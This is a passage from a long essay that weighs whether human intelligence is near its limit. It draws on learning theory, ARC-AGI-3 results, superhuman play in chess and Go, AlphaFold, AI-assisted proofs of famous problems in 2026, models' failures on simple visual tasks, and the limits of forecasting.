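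It is easy to see why this works so well. Suppose that a program of *L* bits produces a sequence of zeros and ones. Whenever the method bets wrongly, at least half of the remaining weight was on programs that have just failed. The total weight starts at no more than 1, so after *m* mistakes at most 2^(−*m*) is left. The true program never fails, so its weight of 2^(−*L*) is still there. Therefore

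2^(−*L*) ≤ 2^(−*m*), which means *m* ≤ *L*.

If a 1,000-bit program produced the sequence, the method makes at most 1,000 mistakes, even if the sequence goes on for ever.

In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter extended the idea from prediction to action. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gave an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ).

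The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ, and *V*(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect there. Simple environments count most. The score has a maximum, so intelligence in this sense has a ceiling. Legg and Hutter did not think humans were near enough to that ceiling to serve as the standard, and, as Goldfeder and colleagues note, called human intelligence "far too limited" for that.

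Nobody can build the perfect learner, because it would have to run infinitely many programs. Some of these never produce anything, and Turing proved that no general method can tell which ones. Even a version limited to 100-bit programs, about the length of a dozen typed characters, would be impractical. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ such programs, and a computer that tested a billion billion of them a second would need about 40,000 years.

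It is hard to say how far people are from the optimum, partly because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, the size of a translator between them. A 10,000-bit translator would be tiny compared with the information in a lifetime of experience, but much larger than the information in a puzzle with three examples. On a short puzzle, being optimal therefore mostly means having started with the right assumptions.

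The standard is also too high to be useful. Someone who sees the binary digits of pi, starting partway through, will think they are random and guess the next digit right half the time. The perfect learner would soon predict every digit, because a short program produces them. By that standard, people and machines are all very far from optimal, and good encryption relies on nobody being able to find such programs in general. The relevant standard for superintelligence is the best learner that could run on real hardware, and nobody knows how good that is.

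### What the no-free-lunch theorem shows

People on both sides of the argument appeal to David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 theorem that no method is better than any other when results are averaged over all possible problems. For example, if all eight sequences of three coin flips are equally likely, then after two heads the third flip is heads half the time, and no way of predicting it can be right more often than that.

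In 2017, Chollet used the no free lunch theorem to argue that general intelligence does not exist, and that human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human. In 2026, Towell used the same theorem against Chollet's comparison of intelligence to a round ball. If every method that does well on some problems does badly on others, Towell argues, then human intelligence is close to optimal only on the kinds of problems evolution tested it on. Our ancestors had to keep track of a few companions, a few steps in making a tool and a few landmarks, and their minds suit problems of that size.

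The theorem alone can't support either conclusion. It averages over all possible problems, and in nearly all of those, past observations don't help predict the future. In our world, a coin that has landed heads a thousand times will probably do so again. MIRI quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called citing the theorem in discussions of the limits of AI "not a promising sign".

MIRI's reply also shows how one learner can be more general than another in a world with patterns. Laplace's rule, an old method of prediction, estimates the chance of heads after *M* heads and *N* tails as

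(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

Before any flips, this method gives heads and tails a chance of one half each. After four heads and no tails, it gives tails a chance of one in six. The table compares it with three other ways of predicting coin flips.

| Predictor | Coin that lands heads 73% of the time | Coin that lands heads 7% of the time | Coin that repeats heads, tails, tails |
|---|---|---|---|
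| Always says 73% | Perfect from the first flip | Wrong for ever | Wrong for ever |
| Laplace's rule | Close after a couple of hundred flips | Close after a couple of hundred flips | Settles on one third and never sees the pattern |
| A person | Roughly right after a while | Roughly right after a while | Soon sees the pattern |
| Solomonoff induction | Close after enough flips | Close after enough flips | Finds this and any other pattern with a short program |

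Each predictor in the table learns a wider range of coins than the one above it, and at worst starts slightly more slowly on a few of them. The theorem doesn't rule out a practical learner between the last two rows. Such a learner would be better than people at nearly everything in the real world, and would do worse only in hypothetical ones.

Goldfeder and colleagues give a more practical version of the argument. They argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each, so a specialist will beat it. This is true when the tasks have nothing in common. But a child who learns to add can do infinitely many sums without a separate lesson for each. General learning is worthwhile because skills can carry over between tasks in this way.

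The theorem does show that "close to optimal" is meaningless unless we specify which problems count. Chollet's definition accounts for this by averaging over a chosen set of tasks. If those are tasks that people evolved to do, it would not be surprising if people were nearly optimal, but we could infer little from this about how close they are to optimal in mathematics or chemistry.

### How much less data people need

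The strongest evidence for Chollet's view is how little data people need to learn. *The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, estimates that someone who hears or reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Companies train their best language models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least 50,000 times as many. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving cars have needed thousands of times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of seeing and moving as practice.

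Evolution probably didn't do most of a person's training in advance, because the human genome can hold at most a few gigabytes, while the connection strengths of a large model fill terabytes. People also take in far more than words through their eyes and ears, perhaps the equivalent of tens of billions of tokens, but those who are blind or deaf from birth miss much of this and are no less intelligent.

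A bigger model needs less data, and the brain has perhaps 20 times as many connections as today's largest models. This helps less than one might expect. According to a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022 while developing a model called Chinchilla, the error of a model with *N* connection strengths and *D* tokens of training data is

*E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28,

where *E* is the irreducible error, which remains even when everything knowable has gone into the prediction, and *A* and *B* are constants. When a company divides its computing power in the best way between size and data, the size term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so it could let the data term grow to 1.82 times its old value and still make no more errors. It would then need 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. That is a small part of a gap of 50,000,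 so the brain must be doing something that these models don't do.

The comparison somewhat overstates the human advantage, because the model uses its trillions of tokens to learn law, chemistry and dozens of languages, which the teenager doesn't learn. The essay answers that models are still slow even at learning one more thing. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, but companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples for a single office skill, then have the model try each task hundreds or thousands of times.

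These comparisons show that people learn much better than machines do under current training methods. But they are little evidence of how close people are to the optimum, because a learner can be much better than another and still be far from the best possible. If anything, a 50,000-fold gap between two working learners is a reason not to assume that the better one has reached the limit.

The essay also explains why companies can tolerate such inefficiency. A person who had to read every public program on the internet before becoming a competent programmer would be a very poor student. A model can learn this way because it reads quickly, and it can then use what it learned in billions of conversations. Even if it learns very inefficiently by Chollet's measure, it can still do the job better than the people who learned it easily.

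### Machines on Chollet's own test

Chollet has also designed tests of how efficiently a system learns, which ought to show whether machines stall near the human level. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, launched the newest test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It has 135 small games on a grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, and the games require only very basic knowledge, such as the idea of an object. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all of the games, while every leading model scored below 1%.

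The score depends on how many moves a player makes compared with a human baseline. If people need 10 moves and a model needs 100, the model scores (10/100)², or 1%. Thinking between moves doesn't lower the score, so the test measures how well a player learns from each move, regardless of how much computing that takes. Chollet said at the launch that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

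Scores improved rapidly. Those in the table come from The Decoder, including its *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), which reports the results that the foundation released on 4 December.

| Model | When in 2026 | Standard set-up | Keeping its reasoning between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
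| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.37% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | Not given |

The last column is controversial. In July the official set-up threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company let the model keep its reasoning and summarise the older parts, it finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes Astra's later score to the surrounding software, or harness, and reports that ARC Prize revised five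 of its figures for Astra after publishing them.

The higher scores seem fairer to compare with people's. A person playing the games also remembers why they made their last move, and would do much worse if that memory were erased each time. Chollet applies a different criterion, objecting to software written for the test but accepting general settings that every customer can use. The distinction matters because Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had written special software, but 0% with the same software on an unfamiliar game.

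These results weaken one argument for the ball. Towell, summarising Chollet's case, cites the original ARC puzzles, on which people scored about 85% and machines with far more data scored much lower. People no longer have that lead. On the second version of the puzzles, the winning score in the foundation's competition rose from 24% to 91% within a year. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. It worked out the rules of each game, wrote them down as compact logical statements, and invented its own shorthand for planning. So a model that needed trillions of tokens of training can learn a new game in about as few moves as a person.

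By Chollet's formula, that training still counts against the model, because everything it learned beforehand goes into the denominator. This makes one small result from the competition interesting. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million connection strengths, trained from scratch, that scored almost 36% on public puzzles from the second version. That is more than the previous year's winner scored on the private puzzles, although the two sets may differ in difficulty.

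ARC-AGI-3 can't measure how far intelligence could go beyond the human level, because its scores are capped near a human baseline. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines that baseline as the upper median of the human players, though The Decoder described it at launch as the second-best of ten. A player can score at most 115% on a level, which requires about 7% fewer moves than the baseline, and at most 100% on a game. A model that needed half as many moves as the baseline would therefore get the same score as one that needed 7% fewer.

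A better test of Chollet's claim would compare people and machines with the fewest moves any player would need to learn the rules, as one can for the box of switches. If people were already within a few per cent of that number, their learning would be close to optimal for this kind of game. The foundation is instead working on a fourth version for 2027, which will test whether machines can come up with new ideas.

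### Tests that don't start from people

Hector Zenil of King's College London thinks that tests like Chollet's only measure whether machines behave like humans. In the Nautilus interview *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he describes a test based on the same theory as Solomonoff induction, in which a model must find the short rule behind some data and use it to predict or generate more. Zenil regards this kind of compression as the core of science. For example, astronomers recorded the planets' positions for centuries, and then a few equations replaced the records.

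Zenil's team calls a system superintelligent if it is flawless at this and predicts everything that isn't random. No human meets that standard, and Zenil says people are not the pinnacle of intelligence, since they are bad at logic and arithmetic and fall for fallacies. But no machine will fully meet it either, because no one can compute the perfect answer in general. The definition puts superintelligence far above the human level but doesn't show that a real machine could get much closer to it than we do.

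Newer versions of language models did worse on Zenil's test than older ones, which he takes as a sign that their makers train them to do well on tests designed around people. Yet the same interview begins with an amateur who used ChatGPT to solve a mathematical problem that had been open for 60 years. If models can get worse at Zenil's test while getting better at research mathematics, the test must leave out much of what makes a mind useful. He adds that such systems now combine language models with symbolic tools, which may explain part of the difference.

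Goldfeder and colleagues judge human ability one skill at a time rather than by a universal measure. They ask whether Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest chess player of all time, is any good at chess. He is superb compared with other people but not compared with a program that a competent engineer could put together today, and they think we call him good only because we judge him by human standards. Evolution made us good at walking and recognising things because our ancestors needed those skills, but they had no need to be good at chess. Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for AI that can learn to beat people at anything important, including tasks that people can't do at all, rather than for human-like generality.

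Chollet could accept all of this. Self-taught chess programs play millions of games against themselves, far more than Carlsen could play in a lifetime, so he may well have learned more from each game than they did. He would then be the better learner, even though he would lose to them.

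## How far machines have passed the best humans in games, proteins and mathematics

A good chess program will inevitably beat Carlsen, whichever of them learns more from each game, which shows that a system can perform far above the best person. In April 2025, Google DeepMind used such results to justify one of the assumptions behind its safety plans. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that there is "no human ceiling", meaning that AI will keep improving at a task after it equals the best person at it. If this is right, people will at some point be unable to check an AI's work without help from other AI.

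Shah and colleagues support the assumption with three claims:

1. Machines are already better than the best people at several clearly defined tasks, including chess, Go and predicting the shapes of proteins.
2. AI systems are becoming more general, so they will probably become superhuman at more and more tasks.
3. There seems to be no principled reason why AI should stop improving once it equals the best people.

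Their main evidence for the last claim, which they call "somewhat anecdotal", is that they looked for such a reason and didn't find one. Chollet's comparison with a ball and the fact that language models learn from human writing are among the possible reasons, but neither shows that machines must stop at the human level on every task. Shah and colleagues also point out that the best programs for games and proteins work quite differently from people, so human limits need not apply to them.

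### Chess, where perfect play is the limit

The best chess program had an Elo rating of 3643 in 2024, against Carlsen's human record of 2882, from 2014. The Elo system turns a lead of *D* points into an expected score per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or 91%. The program's lead is 761 points, which gives

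1 / (1 + 10^(−1.90)) = 1/1.0125 = 98.8%.

This is an expected score, although Shah and colleagues call it an expected win rate. Carlsen would score about 12 points in 1,000 games, for instance by drawing 24 and losing the rest.

The true figure could be somewhat different, because the two ratings come from separate lists, one based on games between programs and the other on games between people. Top players have played hardly any serious matches against programs on equal terms since 2006. The program's rating is also higher than the estimate for perfect play that Vinding used, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

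Still, the best chess program is far stronger than the best human. A player needs a rating of 2500 to become a grandmaster, which is 382 points below Carlsen's record. The best program is rated about twice that far above his record.

Chess engines can't keep improving forever. Chess has a finite number of positions, and every game between perfect players would have the same result. Nearly all experts expect that result to be a draw. If so, even a perfect player can't beat an opponent who makes no serious mistake.

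Chess programs already seem to be close to the limit set by perfect play. In results published in 2018, DeepMind's AlphaZero played 1,000 games against the program Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing 839. It won about 26 times as many games as it lost, but because of the draws it scored only 57%, equivalent to a lead of about 52 Elo points. If today's best program drew nine games out of ten against a perfect player and lost the tenth, the perfect player would score 55%, a lead of just 35 points. The organisers of the main championship for chess programs now start games from deliberately unbalanced positions, because the strongest programs draw nearly every game from the normal starting position.

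There is a limit to how well chess can be played, and the best programs are probably close to it. That limit is far above Magnus Carlsen's level, and nobody could have worked out where it lies by studying human champions.

### What professionals learned from AlphaGo

Go is a better test of how much human experts have left undiscovered. People have played it for more than two thousand years, and Japan has had professional schools since the seventeenth century. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo had started by studying human games. A later version learned without them, only by playing against itself, and became much stronger.

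The margin soon became large. In January 2018, Tencent's Go program Fine Art beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in a game he started with two extra stones on the board. Players use handicaps like this to even out games between people of clearly different strength.

Professionals then started to learn from the programs. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a strong Go program to compare more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021 with the alternatives to each move. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo. Players also began to try more moves that nobody had played before, and these were better than the new moves of earlier years.

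Another team, led by Sukwoong Choi, found a similar improvement in about 25,000 professional games. The improvement was greatest early in the game, and younger players gained the most.

When a program is the judge, a player who memorises the openings it rates highest will score better without understanding them. This may explain part of the improvement, especially early in the game. But the programs beat every human player, so a player whose moves become more like theirs has most likely become stronger.

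In those flat decades before 2016, the best players were not near the limit of the game or of the human brain. Programs then played much better, and the professionals improved within a few years with the same brains. They had been missing ideas that generations of full-time competitors had not found. When experts in other fields stop improving, that is also weak evidence that they have reached a ceiling.

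### What AlphaFold did that people could not

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids quickly and cheaply, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. For half a century, they tried to predict the shape from the order alone.

In a contest held every two years, teams try to predict newly measured protein shapes that the organisers keep secret. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold typically predicted the main part of the protein chain with an error of about one ångström, less than the width of an atom. The next best method's error was nearly three ångströms. By 2022, DeepMind and its partners had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, while experimenters had measured fewer than 200,000 structures in all.

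Shah and colleagues count AlphaFold as superhuman because it predicts protein structures more accurately than the most capable scientists. That is true, but the comparison differs from the one in chess. Unaided humans could hardly do this task at all, and scientists never did it in their heads. The teams that AlphaFold beat also used computer programs, so in one sense one human-built program beat others.

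People had some talent for working out the shapes of proteins. In 2011, players of the puzzle game Foldit worked out the shape of an enzyme from a monkey virus within three weeks, after specialists had failed for over ten years. But the players adjusted a model on a screen while a program scored each attempt, and they could not have done this for 200 million proteins.

AlphaFold also depended on people's work, since it learned from protein structures that experimenters had measured. It could exceed human ability because the right answers it learned from came from measurement rather than human opinion. But once a prediction is as accurate as the experiment, the experiment can't confirm any further improvement.

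### Mathematics from July to December 2026

Chess programs and AlphaFold each do only one thing. In 2025, Shah and colleagues acknowledged that general-purpose systems were still well below human experts on many tasks. Their best example of strong performance by such a system was OpenAI's o1, which had ranked among the top 500 American students in a qualifying round for the US mathematical olympiad.

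General systems improved quickly after that. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version 14 months later. But people wrote these problems and already knew the answers, so even a perfect score would only show that a machine had matched the specialists. Testing whether machines can surpass specialists requires problems that nobody has solved.

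| Problem | Date in 2026 | Who or what solved it | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian conjecture, above two dimensions | July | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude Fable 5 | One short formula |
| Navier–Stokes | 8 September | About 10,000 agents running an internal OpenAI model | A written proof and a version in Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Alpöge, with an internal version of Claude | 17 million lines of Lean |
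| Invariant subspace problem | 2 December | An internal Claude model | Five pages, plus 3,753 lines of Lean |

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A model may make mistakes while it searches for a proof, but an invalid step will not pass the check.

The Jacobian conjecture is about formulas that move the points of a space using only sums and products of their coordinates. According to the conjecture, if such a formula passes a test showing that it doesn't crush or fold the space around any point, another formula of the same kind can undo it. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* explains that Alpöge's formula passes the test but can't be undone. The original two-dimensional version of the conjecture is still unsolved.

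The Navier–Stokes question was whether a smooth fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that it can. The AI agents described a fluid that starts at rest and, under a smooth outside force, forms a whirlpool that shrinks, stretches and spins ever faster, although its energy stays finite. The hard part was making enormous terms in the equations cancel so exactly that the outside force stayed smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called this the most important proof an AI had yet found, by a significant margin, if it survived further scrutiny.

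The Riemann hypothesis remained unsolved until November. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that, apart from some easily explained exceptions, all the points where his zeta function equals zero lie on one line. If so, the number of primes up to any given number stays close to the usual estimate. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge and Claude worked on the problem for about six weeks. Independent specialists confirmed the Lean proof the next day.

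The invariant subspace problem is whether every well-behaved operator on a Hilbert space, a type of infinite-dimensional space, must leave some smaller part of the space in place. An operator is a rule that transforms a whole space at once. If you spin a globe, for example, the points on its axis stay on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace. Claude built an operator that leaves no such part in place. Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) outlines the method, which joins larger and larger finite blocks and adds small disturbances so that the joined blocks approach a single operator on the infinite space. Within each block, repeating the operation eventually sends everything to zero.

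These results support Shah and colleagues' first two claims. Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model available to the public, settled an 87-year-old question.

### Whether people would have solved them anyway

A machine can find a proof twenty years before any mathematician would have. It would be more significant if a machine had thoughts that no person could ever have. The four results differ in which of these they suggest.

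The Jacobian formula is the clearest case of a machine reaching a result before people did. SciTechDaily quotes a remark from 2017 that some smart undergraduate might simply write down a counterexample. In The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg says the result did not change his opinion of what AI can do. He thinks that checking the great many possible formulas is hard for people but not for machines.

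In the Navier–Stokes case, people were already working on a related problem. Willison (2026) writes in a blog post that Alpöge and the New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had spent almost a year on it, with a lot of help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI started its own work on 1 September after hearing a rumour about major results. OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models.

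OpenAI's researchers also steered the search. They gave separate groups of agents different versions of the question, and moved agents from other problems when a result on a simpler set of equations looked promising. They used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

Much of the advantage may have come from the amount of work the agents did. They wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem in 88 hours. At three quarters of a word per token, an expert typist would need nearly 7,000 working years to type that much. A hundred mathematicians could put in that many working years in about 70 years, and the problem had been open for about 90. The comparison is rough, because much of what the agents wrote was probably useless and mathematicians think without typing. But Shah and colleagues, like Mowshowitz, think scale and speed alone could take machines beyond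 anything people achieve.

People might also have proved the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo released an incomplete draft on the same day as Alpöge, after nearly 12 years of work. His former adviser, Brian Conrad, considers it credible, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026). But Masullo himself says the 940-page manuscript is far from ready and has a number of problems, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

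The invariant subspace problem shows a different kind of advantage. In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself reran the Lean proof through three separate checking programs and found no fault. The audit also notes that two papers from 2023 claimed the opposite result. One was by Per Enflo, who had built an operator with no invariant subspace in a broader class of spaces decades earlier. Enflo came to believe that no such operator existed in a Hilbert space, though hardly anyone alive was better prepared to find one.

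### Reading what the machines found

People can follow the argument that Enflo missed. The headline of Antipov (2026), *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("5 pages against a century of research"), emphasizes how short it is. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has already published a step-by-step explanation for human readers. It took a machine to find the proof, but a specialist can now learn it much as they would learn a person's theorem, so it is not an example of a thought beyond human reach.

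This is consistent with universality as a claim about what people can understand in principle. But it offers little reassurance to a person who has to compete with a machine, because the world's experts failed for decades to find an answer short enough to read in one sitting.

The Riemann proof is much harder to read. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, according to the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, no human yet fully understands it. Alpöge doesn't fully understand it either. In a letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he led the project as far as a promising combination of two ideas in a simplified setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him.

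A person who spent ten seconds on each line would need about 24 working years to read 17 million lines. The underlying argument is shorter than the line count suggests, because Lean code spells out steps and background that a paper would leave out. The invariant subspace proof needed about 750 lines of code per page. At that rate, the Riemann proof would be roughly 23,000 pages long, though much of the code may cover background theory rather than new ideas.

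Mathematicians had dealt with proofs of this size before. The classification of the finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, fills more than 10,000 pages by about a hundred authors. Few people, if any, have known all of it in detail, but mathematicians trust it because each part has someone who understands it. The Riemann proof may end up in the same position, though Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify it enormously.

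Claude may not have had the whole proof in its context window at once either. At ten tokens a line, the code would be about 170 million tokens, so a model with a context window of a million tokens could hold less than 1% of it at a time. It would have to work from summaries and notes and rely on Lean for the rest, as a team of people would.

The novelty of a proof's ideas matters more than its length. In October, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement than the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of Oxford, quoted in the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, found that this proof used many things people had already toyed with, but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or "mental capacity" to put together. At first glance, he thought the ideas in the proof of the full hypothesis were completely different.

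It is too early to tell whether specialists can turn those ideas into something they can teach. If they can, then Claude was a better mathematician than anyone else working on the problem, but still of a kind we can understand. If they are still stuck after ten years, the proof will be the best example so far of a result that a machine can reach and people can only verify. Even the explanations that models write can be hard to follow. Buckmaster told Scientific American that the English version of the pair's machine-checked proof was barely readable, so they had to work through it step by step and rewrite it.

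People may also stop trying. In Metz's *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’*, the mathematician Terence Tao compares such systems to gym machines that lift the weights for you, so you don't get any stronger. If mathematicians give up the struggle that used to teach them, more proofs will be beyond them in practice, even though the human brain's limits haven't changed.

### What the same models get wrong

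Machines also have a long record of failing at easy tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

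The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in families of four close variants, and when the models had to be right consistently across a family, their average fell to 86%. The weakest models' scores fell much further. Pictures caused 73% of the wrong answers, and letting a model reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

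Kelly and colleagues chose questions that would make models look bad, so their results don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. At least one of five models from spring 2026 had to get each starting question wrong at least once in four tries, and reviewers kept only those where a failure would seem absurd. Some of the drop to 86% also comes from requiring four correct answers in a row, which anyone who is right 97% of the time and makes mistakes at random will manage only 89% of the time. People make careless mistakes too, and it would be useful to know how a tired person would do on all 544 questions.

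Other visual tests show much larger gaps. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested people and models on 85 problems that require looking back and forth across an image, such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. Three people averaged 96%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, got nine problems right, or about 11%. Claude Fable 5 got three right, in the same month that Alpöge used it to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. The test has only five problems of each type, and newer models may do better. But *HumanSightBench*, a set of 2,876 questions published in November 2026, still found that models were consistently weak at visual tasks that people find easy.

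Machines can have serious weaknesses even in a field they dominate. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program purely to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97% of its games, mostly by letting KataGo build a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, a danger KataGo failed to detect until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a team member and good amateur player, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a leading program. KataGo played far better than any professional in normal positions but much worse in this rare type, where a professional would easily have seen the threat.

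### Peaks and gaps together

If all minds fell on a single line, as the species scale assumes, a system that had passed every living mathematician would already have passed an ordinary person at counting coffee mugs. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* suggests that models might be able to solve the hardest mathematical problems but still struggle to plan a wedding. Expecting a system to be good at everything because it proved the Riemann hypothesis is the same mistake as expecting a chess champion to be a good general.

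The best machines are far better than people at chess, Go and predicting protein structure, which also counts against the claim that human ability is close to the limit on nearly every task. Machines fail at some tasks that people find easy, but this doesn't support the claim either. People are physical systems and can do these tasks, so the failures reflect faults in the machines rather than a limit on intelligence. Their makers may or may not be able to fix these faults. Some disappear quickly, as when scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to above 80% within nine months.

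The gaps do matter for whether today's systems count as superintelligent, because superintelligence has to cover nearly all cognitive tasks. They also matter in ordinary work, where a system that can design an excellent experiment but misreads a dial needs a person to check its readings.

Machines are furthest ahead where they can check their answers without a person's judgment, as Ord would expect. A game has a winner, Lean accepts or rejects a proof, and experimenters can measure a protein. Gautam Mukunda, who wrote the column in The Korea Times, argues that this kind of fast, clear feedback is why AI has transformed mathematics and coding, and that its rapid improvement may not extend far beyond them. The results in this section can't settle whether he is right, because without clear feedback it is also hard to tell whether a machine has passed the best human.

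## Forecasting, persuasion and experiments, where more intelligence may gain little

Regardless of feedback, machines may also stall near the human level because the world limits how well anyone can do some tasks. For example, no amount of thought will reveal when a particular radioactive atom will decay. If people are already close to such limits in politics or medicine, the ceiling claim could be right about much of what matters, even though it is wrong about chess and proofs.

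### What a perfect forecaster still gets wrong

Forecasters usually measure their errors with the Brier score. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines it as the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose that the best probability anyone could give for some event is 0.3. A forecaster who says 0.3 scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, so the expected score is

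0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21.

A forecaster who says 0.4 can expect

0.3 × 0.36 + 0.7 × 0.16 = 0.22.

More generally, if the best obtainable probability is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term is the error that no forecaster can avoid. The second is the forecaster's own error, which is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting what they believe, a property that *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) calls strictly proper. In this example, perfect judgement improves the score by only 0.01.

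A difference that small is hard to detect because, on any one question, the better forecaster either beats the other by 0.07 or loses by 0.13. The two would have to answer about 340 independent questions of this kind before the average gap was twice its standard error, the usual threshold for taking a difference seriously.

The irreducible error also depends on which events the forecaster can tell apart. Suppose 30 out of 100 events happen. Someone who forecasts 30% for each gets a Brier score of 0.21. Someone who can sort the events into 50 with a 10% chance and 50 with a 50% chance gets 0.17. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a method from 1973 that splits the Brier score into three parts. Uncertainty is the 0.21 from the events themselves. Resolution is the 0.04 by which the second forecaster lowers the score by telling the events apart.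 Reliability measures whether events that a forecaster calls 30% likely happen 30% of the time.

So nobody can find the limit from the best scores alone. If every expert scores 0.17, that may be the best possible, or they may all be missing a distinction that would improve their forecasts. The psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015 that superforecasters, the people who do best in forecasting tournaments, could tell what would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, so the ordinary forecasters' results were well short of the limit.

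### Why better measurements buy so little in a chaotic system

In some systems there are good reasons to expect a limit. A system is chaotic if tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. Suppose that the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. If instruments become *k* times more precise, the forecast stays useful for an extra

2 × log₂ *k* days.

Making measurements a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast by only about 20 days, because the smaller starting error grows back to its old size after ten doublings. Measurements a million times more accurate would extend it by 40 days. To extend it by a year, they would have to be about 10⁵⁵ times more accurate.

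The real atmosphere is harder to predict than this, because errors in the smallest swirls of air grow much faster and then spread to larger ones. Weather forecasts become random about 15 days out, according to a September 2026 Hindustan Times report, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

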